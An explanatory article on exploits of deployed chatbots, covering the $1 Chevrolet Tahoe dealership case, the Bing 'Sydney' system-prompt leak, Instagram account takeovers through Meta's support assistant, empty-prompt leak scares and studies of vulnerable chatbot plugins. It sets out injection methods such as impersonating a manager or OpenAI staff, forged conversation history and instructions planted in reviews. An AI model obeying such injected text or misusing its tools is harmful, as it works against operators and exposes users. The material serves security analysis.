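# Real-world exploits of deployed AI chatbots and what they show about security

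## How can a chatbot be exploited, and what counts as proof that one was?

A deployed chatbot is a language-model system that a company has opened to its customers, its staff or the public. Many only answer questions, but others can also look up orders, send emails or change account settings. Exploiting a chatbot means getting it to do or disclose something its operator, the company running it, did not intend, usually at the expense of the operator or another user. Public cases go back to 2022. They include a car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1, a suspicion that ChatGPT returned strangers' conversations in reply to empty messages, and the takeover of Instagram accounts in 2026 through a support assistant run by Meta, Instagram's owner. Different things went wrong in these three cases, and the evidence ranges from one person's hunch to a company's filing with a state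 attorney general.

### The parts of a chatbot

A chatbot is built around a model, a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. On its own, the model has no access to a particular shop's refund policy or anyone's order, so the operator adds other components. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the software places before the user's text. A document store holds help pages, policies and manuals, which the software searches for passages relevant to a question. Tools are functions the model can call, for example to send an email, look up an order or reset a password. The chatbot also relies on ordinary web software, such as a login page, a database, and code that carries messages back and forth.

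Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that her parcel is a week late and asks for the delivery charge back. The web page sends her message to the shop's server, along with a record of which account she is logged in to. Code on the server then combines the system prompt, a description of the available tools, the conversation so far, a few paragraphs of refund policy and her message into one long text. This text is the context window, which is everything the model reads before it answers, no matter who wrote it. The model gets no other information about the customer or the shop.

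The model's first output is probably a short string in an agreed format that names the order-lookup tool and an order number. The model cannot open the database itself, so the server's code recognises the format, runs the lookup and adds the result to the context window. The model then runs again on the longer text, and this time it may name the refund tool and an amount. The code pays or declines the refund and adds the outcome to the context window. On its last run, the model writes the reply that the customer sees.

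When a chatbot handles a refund request, its context window may contain text from the operator, the customer, the author of the refund policy and the order database. Conventional code then issues the refund based on the model's output, and may or may not check the amount and the account. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent in this position to a human support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. Employers expect some customers to mislead such a worker, so they use fixed systems to cap refunds, however convincing the customer is.

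### Why instructions and data run together

Older software has a version of this problem that programmers have largely solved. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types text into a web form and the database executes it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

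Nothing inside a language model separates data from instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C writes that there is "only ever 'next token'". A sentence from the operator and a sentence from a stranger both enter the model as tokens, and both affect its prediction of what comes next.

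Developers usually wrap each stretch of text in tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). The model is supposed to put the system prompt above the user's messages and treat tool output as information, not instructions. To test how much the tags affect the model, the researchers trained simple classifiers on its internal activity, using identical web text in different tags so that only the tags differed. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's text. The scores depended almost entirely on the style of the writing, not the tags. These figures come from one fairly small open model,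 though the researchers found the same pattern in others. They are evidence about how prompt injection works and do not give a failure rate for any particular product.

Few people who work on prompt injection expect it to be fully solved. David C thinks it may never be possible to mitigate it the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. But according to OpenAI, newer models are less vulnerable to crude planted commands than early ones were, and attackers have responded with messages that resemble scams aimed at office workers.

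### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term prompt injection for this weakness on 12 September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, abandoned a translation task because the passage contained a contrary instruction. Developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and the user's text into a single string, the same practice that had made SQL injection possible. Willison hoped for something like a parameterised query for prompts, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the day. Within three days of his original post, there was a real target, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote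 work. Users promptly got it to publish nonsense and mock threats under the company's name.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. The injection is direct when the person using the chat types that text, as the Twitter users did. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, an attacker places the text in an email, file or web page that the model reads for someone else. They tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page a user had open in the Edge browser, and found that text on the page could steer the chatbot even when the text was invisible to the user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV because a recruiter's software will pass the CV to a model for scoring.

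*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injection by whether the user is the attacker or the victim. In indirect injection, the user is the victim. Indirect injection also scales better, since a single poisoned page can affect every user whose chatbot retrieves it. The paper also distinguishes both forms from jailbreaking, which is getting a model past its trained refusals. An attacker who injects only a request for something the model does every day, such as forwarding a message, doesn't need a jailbreak.

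The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, counts accidents as well as attacks in its definition, which Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reproduces. A user or a web page can make a model misbehave without anyone intending harm. The definition is sensible for engineers, who have to fix the fault either way, but it is too broad for anyone asking whether a crime has occurred, because an incident can meet it with no culprit.

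### Where the failure can lie

Prompt injection causes only some chatbot failures. If the shop in the late-parcel example paid the customer $500 for a $5 delivery charge, there are several possible causes. Her wording may have led the model to approve the larger amount. The operator may have connected a refund tool with no upper limit. Or the payment code may have misplaced a decimal point after the model output the correct amount. More than one of these can be true, and each needs a different fix.

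"Persuaded" is shorthand here for text in the context window making an unwanted output likely. If the chatbot has no tools, the direct result is only text, such as an embarrassing reply, a promise the company never authorised, or a disclosure of the system prompt. That text can still be expensive for the company, but it doesn't change anything in the company's systems.

A chatbot with tools can use its own authority to do something that the person instructing it has no right to do. Computer security has called this fault the "confused deputy" since the 1980s. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write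 in the compiler's home directory, which held usage statistics and the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the notes, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to keep its own permissions separate from those of the person it was working for.

A confused deputy is a program with authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks it. Hardy's account fits chatbots well because the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became dangerous when somebody gave it an extra permission. Hardy could repair the design by making the compiler state whose authority it was using for each file. A language model has no comparably clean fix, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises planning for the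 worst an attacker could do with direct use of every tool the model can call, and putting the limits in conventional code outside the model. OWASP calls the underlying design fault excessive agency, meaning too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act without a check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's August 2026 ranking of risks in language-model applications.

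A chatbot service can leak data through an ordinary software bug that doesn't involve the model. For example, its code can mix up two sessions and show one user data that belongs to another, which is called a cross-user leak. Web services had bugs like this long before chatbots. Because users see only the chat, such a bug can look to them just like a manipulated model.

Insiders and outsiders may also describe the same event differently. In the Instagram case, Meta said in its breach notice, quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, that the support tool "worked properly". It blamed a bug in a separate code path that should have checked an email address. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* called the assistant a confused deputy, and Willison (2026) thought the episode hardly qualified as prompt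 injection. The three descriptions are compatible. The missing check was a bug, and it did so much damage because Meta had connected the assistant to account recovery.

### Grades of evidence

Exploits are harder to prove in chatbots than in other software because chatbots hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent, invented output that may look like real data. A screenshot that shows a stranger's name, address and medical complaint may record a leak, or just as easily a plausible person the model made up. AI Incident Database's *I Think I Found a Privacy Exploit in ChatGPT* (2023), the empty-message report, is open to this doubt, since its writer first took the odd replies for hallucinations and only later suspected that they belonged to other people.

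Security agencies already have rules for deciding whether a flaw has been exploited. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. To be listed, CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires a flaw to have a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities), a clear remedy, and reliable evidence that someone exploited it without the system owner's permission. A failed attempt counts, even against a decoy, but scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* sets out a scale with three grades, Unreported, Proof-of-Concept and Attacked. Its top grade is easier to meet than CISA's standard, because a flaw can be graded Attacked once a toolkit for exploiting it exists, even if no actual attack has been reported.

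Neither scheme fits chatbots well. CISA defines exploitation as the running of malicious code, whereas a person attacking a chatbot may send nothing but a courteous English sentence. And an operator usually repairs a hosted chatbot on its own servers, which leaves customers no update to install and may leave the flaw without a CVE. With some adjustment, though, the same ideas yield four grades:

- Suspected: someone has reported strange behaviour, and an innocent explanation such as hallucination remains open.
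- Demonstrated: researchers, or others acting openly, have shown that an attack works without harming real victims. Such a demonstration is a proof of concept, and many reach the operator through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws.
- Exploited in the wild: people other than researchers have used the attack against real targets. As in CISA's rule, an attempt is enough.
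- Harm confirmed by the operator: the company has itself acknowledged that people or systems suffered. Meta did so in its entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), which gives 20,225 people affected.

The grades rank the strength of the evidence, not the danger. A serious flaw can stay at "demonstrated" because the operator fixed it in time. The two can differ widely, as OWASP's 2026 list shows. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried.

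The dealership case falls between two grades, though "demonstrated" is the fairer description. The chatbot was live and the user was not a researcher, which both fit "exploited in the wild", but he published the exchange himself and did not get a car from it.

| Case | Grade of evidence | Place of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dealership chatbot agrees to sell a car for $1 | Demonstrated, by a member of the public | The model was persuaded |
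| Empty prompts to ChatGPT return unexplained answers | Suspected | Surrounding software, if any real data leaked; otherwise hallucination |
| Instagram takeovers through Meta's support assistant | Harm confirmed by the operator | A missing check in the surrounding software, combined with the assistant's authority over account recovery |

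## How did a car dealership's chatbot come to agree to sell a car for $1?

On 16 December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was browsing the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealership about an hour south of San Jose. A chat window labeled "powered by ChatGPT" popped up. White wondered how general the chatbot was, so he asked for something as remote from cars as he could think of. According to VentureBeat, he asked for a Python program to solve the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the chatbot wrote one.

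Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) recounts that White posted screenshots on Mastodon, where they drew thousands of likes and reposts. Within hours someone had copied them to X. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* also traces them to Threads. Strangers then went to the dealership's site to see what else the chatbot would do. One of them posted a long chat in which the chatbot appeared to recommend a Ford pickup.

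White only asked the chatbot a question, which was hardly an attack. Colin Fraser, an X user, went further by posing as a manager at the dealership and telling the chatbot what deal to offer. The Decoder reports that the price of a used 2020 Chevrolet Trax fell from $18,633 to $17,300. The offer also came to include a car cover with Fraser's initials on it, a test drive with a restaurant visit, and a luxury weekend at a resort. The chatbot proposed closing the deal in the chat.

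Chris Bakke, a technology executive, had the exchange that made the case famous. He told the chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said and to end each reply with a set phrase calling the offer legally binding. Then he asked for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe SUV on a budget of one dollar. The chatbot accepted and added "no takesies backsies". Gizmodo's *I’d Buy That for a Dollar* points out that Bakke had supplied those words.

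Reports differ on the Tahoe's normal price, and so on the size of the discount. VentureBeat gives a starting list price of $58,195, while WardsAuto, a trade publication, gives a base price of $53,659. Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot into ‘selling’ him a Chevy* puts a fully loaded one at more than $76,000. Optional extras explain the highest figure, but not the difference of about $4,500 between the two base prices.

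Upworthy reports that the dealership did not honour the $1 deal. WardsAuto writes that humans there "ultimately killed the deal", which suggests the sale went further than anyone has documented. When Business Insider called the dealership, a salesperson knew of some strange activity on the website but little else. Whether a chatbot's offer can bind a dealer is a separate legal question.

### Why the chatbot agreed

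When Bakke offered one dollar, the context window already held the system prompt and his instruction to agree with everything. His instructions made the model likely to accept the offer and end its reply with the phrase he had requested. Ordinary code could have compared the offer with the list price and blocked the reply, but no report of the case mentions such a check.

The chatbot came from Fullpath, a company that sells marketing and sales software to car dealers. Fullpath had begun offering chatbots built on ChatGPT about six months earlier. Gizmodo found that the company told dealers setup took "zero effort" because they only had to paste a snippet of code into their website. The underlying model could write software and poetry as well as discuss cars, and only the instructions added to it made it a car dealer's assistant.

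Those instructions appear to have been minimal, though this is an inference from what the chatbot did, because the press reports do not reproduce the system prompt. *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, in The Autopian, printed a statement in which Fullpath described its product as a "limited version of ChatGPT-4" that gave no access to the full model. White's fluid-dynamics program seems inconsistent with that description. A prompt that confined the chatbot to cars might well have stopped White, but it is less clear that it would have stopped Fraser, whose entire conversation was about buying a car.

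The consequences were small because the chatbot's reply didn't go to any sales system. Fullpath had linked its chatbots to dealers' systems so that they could give shoppers specific information, but none of the reports describes a tool for drawing up a contract or changing a price. The chatbot's commercial purpose was to generate enquiries for the dealership's staff to follow up. Each chat also carried a disclaimer that the AI could be inaccurate and that shoppers should verify everything with the dealership.

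Some chatbots do have authority over prices. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the British mattress company Eve Sleep was using Nibble, a chatbot built to haggle. George McGowan, a software engineer in London, tried to make it drop its instructions and sell him a mattress for £500. Nibble refused and made a counter-offer, and he ended up paying £870 instead of £940. Fraser's discount was almost the same size, also a little over 7%, but the Watsonville dealership had not deployed its chatbot to negotiate. Other people tried to trick Nibble after seeing McGowan's post. Nibble's cofounder, Jamie Ettedgui, told Fortune that none succeeded, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

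### What the vendor's logs showed

Aharon Horwitz, Fullpath's chief executive, learned of the problem on the Sunday from an automated alert about unusual traffic on a client's website. Moments later an employee shared one of the posts, and they both recognised the chatbot as Fullpath's. The company soon shut it down on the Watsonville site. Before that, according to The Decoder, someone had added a new restriction, but a user got round it by claiming to be Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

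Horwitz told Business Insider that the pranksters had been "at it for hours" and had failed far more often than they succeeded. The reporter read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often rejected silly requests and insisted on talking about cars. Horwitz also said that the chatbot had never disclosed confidential dealership data.

Fullpath's published figures are harder to reconcile. The company told The Autopian that there had been more than 3,000 attempts "to hack the chat" and that the chatbot had thwarted every one. A few days later, in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023) reported hundreds of hacking attempts, all of which failed. He also reported another 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things, of which 99% failed and about 30 worked. Perhaps Fullpath had earlier counted an attempt as successful only if it extracted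 dealership data.

Anyone with a web browser could try to trick this chatbot for free, as often as they liked, and a single screenshot of a successful attempt was enough to embarrass the dealership. Even a failure rate of one in a hundred was therefore too high, though it would be respectable if attackers had to pay for each attempt.

Horwitz's post is also the best evidence that the $1 exchange happened. It lists a car priced at a dollar among the things that people had got the chatbot to repeat after them, and a vendor would have had every reason to say if the screenshots were fake. The Autopian could not authenticate the screenshots, because the chatbots refused anything unrelated to cars when its writer tried them about a day after the first posts.

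VentureBeat reported similar incidents at other dealerships, some of which began disabling their chatbots. Horwitz estimated that several hundred dealers were using the chatbots. Gizmodo's reporter got Quirk Chevrolet's chatbot in Massachusetts to discuss Harry Potter and espionage and to write a poem about Chevrolet before the service blocked the conversation. The Autopian offered John Elway Chevrolet's chatbot $1 for an electric Blazer, but it refused. Fullpath had by then released an update meant to identify and ban pranksters. Upworthy says live chat later returned to the Watsonville site, apparently without the ability to negotiate.

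### Other early failures in public

The Twitter bot hijacked in September 2022 belonged to Remoteli.io, a site that collects listings for remote jobs. It normally answered tweets with bland praise of remote work, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022). Hundreds of people joined in once the trick spread, and the bot soon shut down. Willison told Ars Technica that if only the user sees a tool's output, the exploit probably does no harm beyond an embarrassing screenshot. The Watsonville case fits that description well, but Remoteli.io was more exposed because anyone on Twitter could read its bot's replies.

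In February 2023, Microsoft opened its Bing Chat search assistant to a limited group of testers. A day later Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got the chatbot to print its system prompt, which gave it the codename Sydney and told it not to disclose that name. The next day another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same instructions by posing as an OpenAI developer, which made it less likely that the chatbot had invented them. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reports that Liu's original method stopped working by that Friday and that he then found another. Microsoft confirmed the following week that the text was genuine. The leak exposed no customer data, but it gave operators an early reason not to put secrets in system prompts.

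In January 2024 the delivery company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer and criticised the company (Gregory, 2024, *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*). DPD blamed an error that followed a system update and disabled the AI part of the service (Fortune, 2024). If DPD was right, it had accidentally loosened the chatbot's restrictions. The customer could also have goaded the chatbot, because an update can remove a restriction without anyone noticing until a user tests it. Operators change prompts and models often, so a chatbot that behaved well in testing may behave differently a month later.

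### Was the dealership a one-off?

Chevrolet of Watsonville had installed a ready-made chatbot from an outside supplier, as thousands of small organisations do. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 17 chatbot plugins, which let website owners install a chatbot without building one. Seven were for WordPress, the most common software for running websites, and ten worked on any site. A search of a public web archive found the plugins on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 by April 2025. Users included local governments, universities and international airports.

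These counts overstate the number of working chatbots. When the researchers checked 200 of the sites by hand, 125 had a chatbot that answered questions. Many of the others had run out of OpenAI credit or were misconfigured. The study also left out expensive products for large companies, such as Zendesk and Intercom, which the researchers expected to be less prone to these risks.

Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, did not check that the conversation history they passed to the model was genuine. A visitor could make invented text look like the chatbot's own earlier replies and, in seven of the eight, like instructions from the operator, which models are trained to rank above the user's messages. In the researchers' tests, this fault made attacks three to eight times as effective. None of the eight plugins showed the site owner any sign of such tampering, so a lack of complaints from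 owners is weak evidence of how often it happened.

A more common fault was that plugins didn't separate the website owner's words from those of outsiders, such as customer reviews, when copying text from the site into the chatbot's document store. Fifteen plugins could do this, which makes indirect prompt injection possible through a posted review. Seven plugins increased the risk by giving the copied text the same priority as operator instructions.

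To see how many real shops were exposed, the researchers picked 100 e-commerce sites that used the most popular plugin and asked their chatbots about existing customer complaints. Thirteen answered with details from reviews. The researchers planted nothing, so the figure measures exposure, not attacks. It covers only one plugin, and they think it is probably too low, partly because they asked each chatbot at most five questions.

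The study also shows that thin system prompts are common. The researchers used the history fault to obtain the system prompts of 219 out of 300 live chatbots, again all on the most popular plugin. Asking for the prompt had worked on only 1%, so by then models were fairly good at keeping these instructions secret when the software around them was sound. Of the prompts obtained, 97% included an instruction to refuse questions outside the chatbot's remit, but 36% followed a pattern that cast the chatbot as a helpful sales agent and set no strict limits on unrelated tasks. About three-quarters were minor variations on standard templates, many of them the plugin's own, so for most shops the wording came mainly from the supplier.

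Kaya and colleagues then built a simulated shop selling water bottles and tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Among other things, they tested whether the chatbot would write computer code, much as White had asked the Watsonville chatbot to do. When the simulated attacker could only type into the chat like any other visitor, this worked occasionally under a loose system prompt and never under one that told the model to stick to its role. When a plugin let the attacker's text pass as something other than a user's message, the success rate ranged from 25% to 100%, depending on the set-up. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. However, the checks are missing from the plugins' own code, and switching to a newer model does not add them.

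Strict system prompts did much less to protect tools. The researchers tried to make the chatbot misuse a notification tool by sending a suspicious link to the shop's whole staff. Telling the model to stay in its role did not prevent this, and in some configurations the attack succeeded more often with the stricter prompt. Plugins were adding tools quickly. The most popular plugin introduced them in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots with tools switched on. Of these, 42 had functions written by the site's own developers. Leaked descriptions suggested that some of these functions could look up orders or help recover passwords.

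Nearly all of this belongs under "demonstrated" on the scale of evidence, since the people probing the chatbots were researchers, but one plugin maker's repairs may be evidence of actual misuse. The researchers reported the history fault to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, had moved the conversation history to its own servers. It had also issued stricter default prompts that explicitly forbade coding, which the researchers think was probably a response to abuse that its users had reported. If so, people were still using other websites' chatbots for coding, as White had in Watsonville.

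The maker of the second most popular plugin left the fault in place because some of its customers relied on editing messages, but it added a warning to its logs. Most of the others never replied or took no action. The researchers also told the makers of the two most popular plugins about the risk from customer reviews, and neither had acted by the time the study came out.

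## Did empty prompts make ChatGPT reveal other people's conversations?

In the spring of 2023, a developer who posts as tanepiper was writing a program that used OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software send prompts to the company's models. Because of a mistake in the code, the program sent empty prompts. The API still returned coherent replies, each on a different subject. Some were stock introductions from an AI model, and others gave information about people, places and ideas that the developer hadn't asked about.

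The developer turned the mistake into a bot that sent an empty prompt every hour and posted the reply on the social network Mastodon. The AI Incident Database's copy of the developer's write-up includes some of these replies. One defends tattooing in South Korea, another reassures someone attracted to fictional characters, and a third ranks the ten most-used emojis. None contains a name, an address or anything else that could identify a user.

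After about a month, on 14 April 2023, tanepiper wrote that a large proportion of the replies were probably meant for other people. The suspected cause was a bug that made the service return somebody else's reply when a prompt was empty. The suspicion was reasonable because a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' chats the month before, as Gizmodo reported. Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, linked to the post the day it appeared and took it as further evidence that OpenAI was a bad actor.

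The post also offered two innocent explanations: the model might be hallucinating or repeating pieces of its training data. In either case, tanepiper argued, ChatGPT would be little better than a Markov chain, a simple text generator that typically chooses each word by looking at the previous word or two. But text generated that way soon drifts off topic. ChatGPT's replies stayed on one subject for hundreds of words because the model takes account of everything it has already written, which it can do even without a question to answer.

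The developer also reported the problem to OpenAI's bug bounty program, which the company Bugcrowd runs. According to a later version of the post, on a page headed by a newer essay, *The Man With No Brains* (2026), Bugcrowd first closed the report as not applicable, with a response about the model. When tanepiper pointed out that the report was about the API, a Bugcrowd employee explained that a model with no query starts from a random token and builds on it. The employee wrote that the result was a hallucination with "no security impact". The developer accepted this for the time being.

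That reply is the closest thing to an official finding on the 2023 report, but it is fairly weak evidence. It came from a contractor and explained how models behave in general. Nothing in it suggests that anyone checked OpenAI's logs to see where the published replies came from.

### A second report, in 2025

On 29 May 2025, a security researcher who uses the name requilence was transcribing long audio recordings with an OpenAI model. For some recordings, the model returned unrelated text in various languages and on different subjects. The researcher emailed OpenAI an encrypted report that day, avoiding the bug bounty because of its secrecy terms, and received an automated acknowledgement. A follow-up on 10 June got no human reply. On 15 July, after waiting the 45 days researchers often give a company to respond, requilence publicly warned that OpenAI was exposing replies meant for other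 users, but left out the technical details.

The evidence looked stronger than in 2023. The texts began like replies to a question, and some referred to what the supposed user had asked. The most convincing was a detailed financial report on an obscure company in Kazakhstan, with ratio calculations and Cyrillic headings. When requilence asked ChatGPT for the same report with web search turned off, it said it had no such figures in its training data. The researcher concluded that the report must have come from another user's session with web search turned on.

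Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, raised several good objections in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces. Commenters asked how requilence could know that the company's figures were right, since an outsider couldn't check private figures and a model could have picked up public ones from a public source. One commenter noted that models have no awareness of what they were trained on, so ChatGPT's denial proved little. Another had seen the same behaviour in 2023 and taken it for a leak, before tracing it to faulty API calls in the software they were using. At first requilence denied that empty prompts were to blame and insisted that the figures were real.

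OpenAI's security team replied on 16 July. The audio service converts each recording into tokens, and the number of tokens doesn't depend strictly on its length. Some recordings just under the limit of 1,500 seconds produced too many tokens, and a bug then cut the entire input instead of returning an error. The model effectively received an empty query and wrote a reply to it. OpenAI said that none of the output came from other users, and that its text models also reply to empty queries.

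The researcher then retracted the claim and apologised. Most figures in the company report were round numbers, such as 17,000,000 and 25,000,000, and did not match public filings or press reports. The mistake is understandable because requilence had sent up to 25 minutes of speech and seen no error message. Requilence wrote that OpenAI had confirmed a fix was already live, but an OpenAI employee in the thread described it as still in progress.

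The round figures removed the best evidence for a leak but did not rule one out. ChatGPT might have invented them for a real customer's report and then sent that report to the wrong person. The bug OpenAI found in the audio service makes the innocent explanation convincing because it accounts for both the missing transcript and the strange text.

A similar report from the same month has no such explanation. In *OpenAI Shows Someone Else's Conversations*, Badugu (2025) describes uploading screenshots to GPT-4o and asking for the text in them. The replies instead contained an overdue loan notice, a record of a withdrawal in Nigerian naira and a biblical quotation. Badugu thought the loan notice was too specific to be a hallucination because it gave an amount and the last four digits of an account number. But it also named the lender as "XYZ Finance Ltd." and showed Xs for most of the phone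 number. These look like placeholders, although a real person might also have uploaded a template or hidden the details. Badugu mentions no reply from OpenAI, so this case remains "suspected".

### How a model answers when there is no question

When the prompt is empty, the context window still holds the tags for the user's turn, with nothing between them, and the tag that opens the assistant's turn. In the conversations used for training, a helpful reply nearly always followed that last tag, so the most probable continuation is the beginning of a helpful reply, even though there is nothing to reply to.

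To continue the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, according to a commenter in *What happens when you send a blank context window* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The software draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After an empty message, the most likely first token might be "Hello", which would lead to a greeting. But suppose that "The" has a 4% chance and happens to come up. With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the reply might continue like this:

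| Reply so far | Next token drawn | Probability of that token |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | The | 4% |
| The | most | 10% |
| The most | common | 50% |
| The most common | reasons | 20% |
| The most common reasons | for | 95% |
| The most common reasons for | chest | 0.1% |

The last draw in the table, "chest", determines the subject of a reply that could otherwise have gone on to discuss divorce, engine trouble or thousands of other things. The next token might then have a 90% chance of being "pain", and the choices that follow are much narrower. This opening comes from a real reply that tanepiper's bot received in May 2023, now in the bot's archive, *Polly The Stochastic Parrot*. The reply went on to list causes of chest pain and breathing difficulty in teenagers, including panic attacks, asthma and muscle strain. A reader could easily imagine that a worried parent had asked the question.

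Multiplying the six probabilities gives about four in ten million, so this particular opening would be extremely rare. Its rarity isn't suspicious, because a reply that gets past the greeting has to be about something, and almost any specific subject is improbable in advance. A strange reply is evidence of a leak only if a leak would have made it more likely. Coherence and a definite subject aren't evidence of a leak, because an invented reply would have them too.

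The random draw also explains why people have trouble reproducing these replies. A developer started the forum thread in April 2025 after accidentally sending GPT-4.1 one line naming a piece of software, with no user message. Three attempts produced a draft email about onboarding forms, a marketing plan and a comparison of two electric trucks. The developer wondered whether the replies belonged to another customer. About eleven hours later, the same request produced an ordinary offer of help. An intermittent leak could produce this pattern, but so could four random draws from a wide range of possible openings.

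The Bugcrowd employee told tanepiper that the first token was "completely" random, which is not quite right. If every token had an equal chance, most replies would begin with a meaningless fragment. One sample in the forum thread, apparently generated with the randomness turned up, is a jumble of word fragments from several languages. OpenAI described the behavior more accurately in 2025, when it said the output started in a place that was random but likely.

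### Experiments on open models

Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's servers, but they can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where there are no strangers' conversations to leak. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran two versions of Meta's Llama 3 this way and gave them only the tags that normally come before a user's message. The models wrote the missing messages themselves, for example a question about which materials to use for building a nest. In a second step, the same models answered those questions.

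The researchers collected 4 million of these questions and answers. In the set from the larger model, more than half of the questions asked for information, and many of the rest concerned creative writing, advice, planning or mathematics, much like real users' requests. The exchanges were also realistic enough to train another model. A basic version of Llama 3 trained on 300,000 of them did about as well as Meta's own chat version on one test of following instructions, although it was weaker at reasoning and mathematics. Text that reads like a real conversation may therefore not come from a real user.

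The experiment differs from the ChatGPT cases because Xu and colleagues stopped the text before the user's message, so the model wrote the user's part. OpenAI's service adds the tags itself and starts the assistant's turn, so the model would normally write only an answer.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models from four families short openings that suggested no subject, such as "Actually,", and collected 256,000 samples. Most of the text was coherent, and it covered more than a hundred subjects, including law, cooking and archaeology. The output differed by family. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, while Llama produced more text about literature and psychology. Alibaba's Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

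These preferences suggest that the subjects came from the model. If unexplained replies came from other customers' conversations, their subjects would depend mainly on what those customers wanted to know. The study matches an empty ChatGPT prompt less closely, though, because the openings contained a few words or some punctuation and the researchers left out the usual tags. When they put the tags back, the output was often just a question about what the user wanted. The replies to tanepiper's bot included both greetings like this and long answers to questions the bot hadn't sent.

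### Memorised training text

The other innocent explanation in tanepiper's post, that the replies were pieces of training data, could still involve real people's information. Models memorise some of the text they learn from and occasionally reproduce it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues showed that an outsider could extract such text from ChatGPT, as Xu and colleagues note in their survey. IBTimes UK's *Reasearchers Make ChatGPT Reveal Personal User Data By Using A Simple Prompt* misleadingly described the result as a release of user data. The researchers had recovered text from the model's training data, not from other customers' chats. A person's details could appear in that text even if they had never used ChatGPT.

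Models seem to reproduce memorised text more often without a prompt than with an ordinary one. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To* (2026) compares the output of several open models with no prompt, with ordinary prompts, and under prefix attacks, in which researchers give a model the beginning of a training document and check whether it continues with the original text. The models reproduced about as much training text with no prompt as under prefix attacks, and much less with ordinary prompts. One model, DFM Decoder, wrote mostly Danish without a prompt, and 11% of those outputs contained a passage of at least 50 tokens from a single training collection. Some of tanepiper's replies could therefore have included memorised passages, a possibility that Bugcrowd's answer did not address.

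A model can also reproduce the outline of a training example while changing its details. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They gave it only the start of a conversation's formatting and compared what it wrote with the examples that had taught it to answer questions. They found almost no copies when they compared wording, but at least ten times as many close matches, by their conservative estimate, when they compared meaning. In one match, the model had reproduced an arithmetic question and its correct answer but changed all four wrong options.

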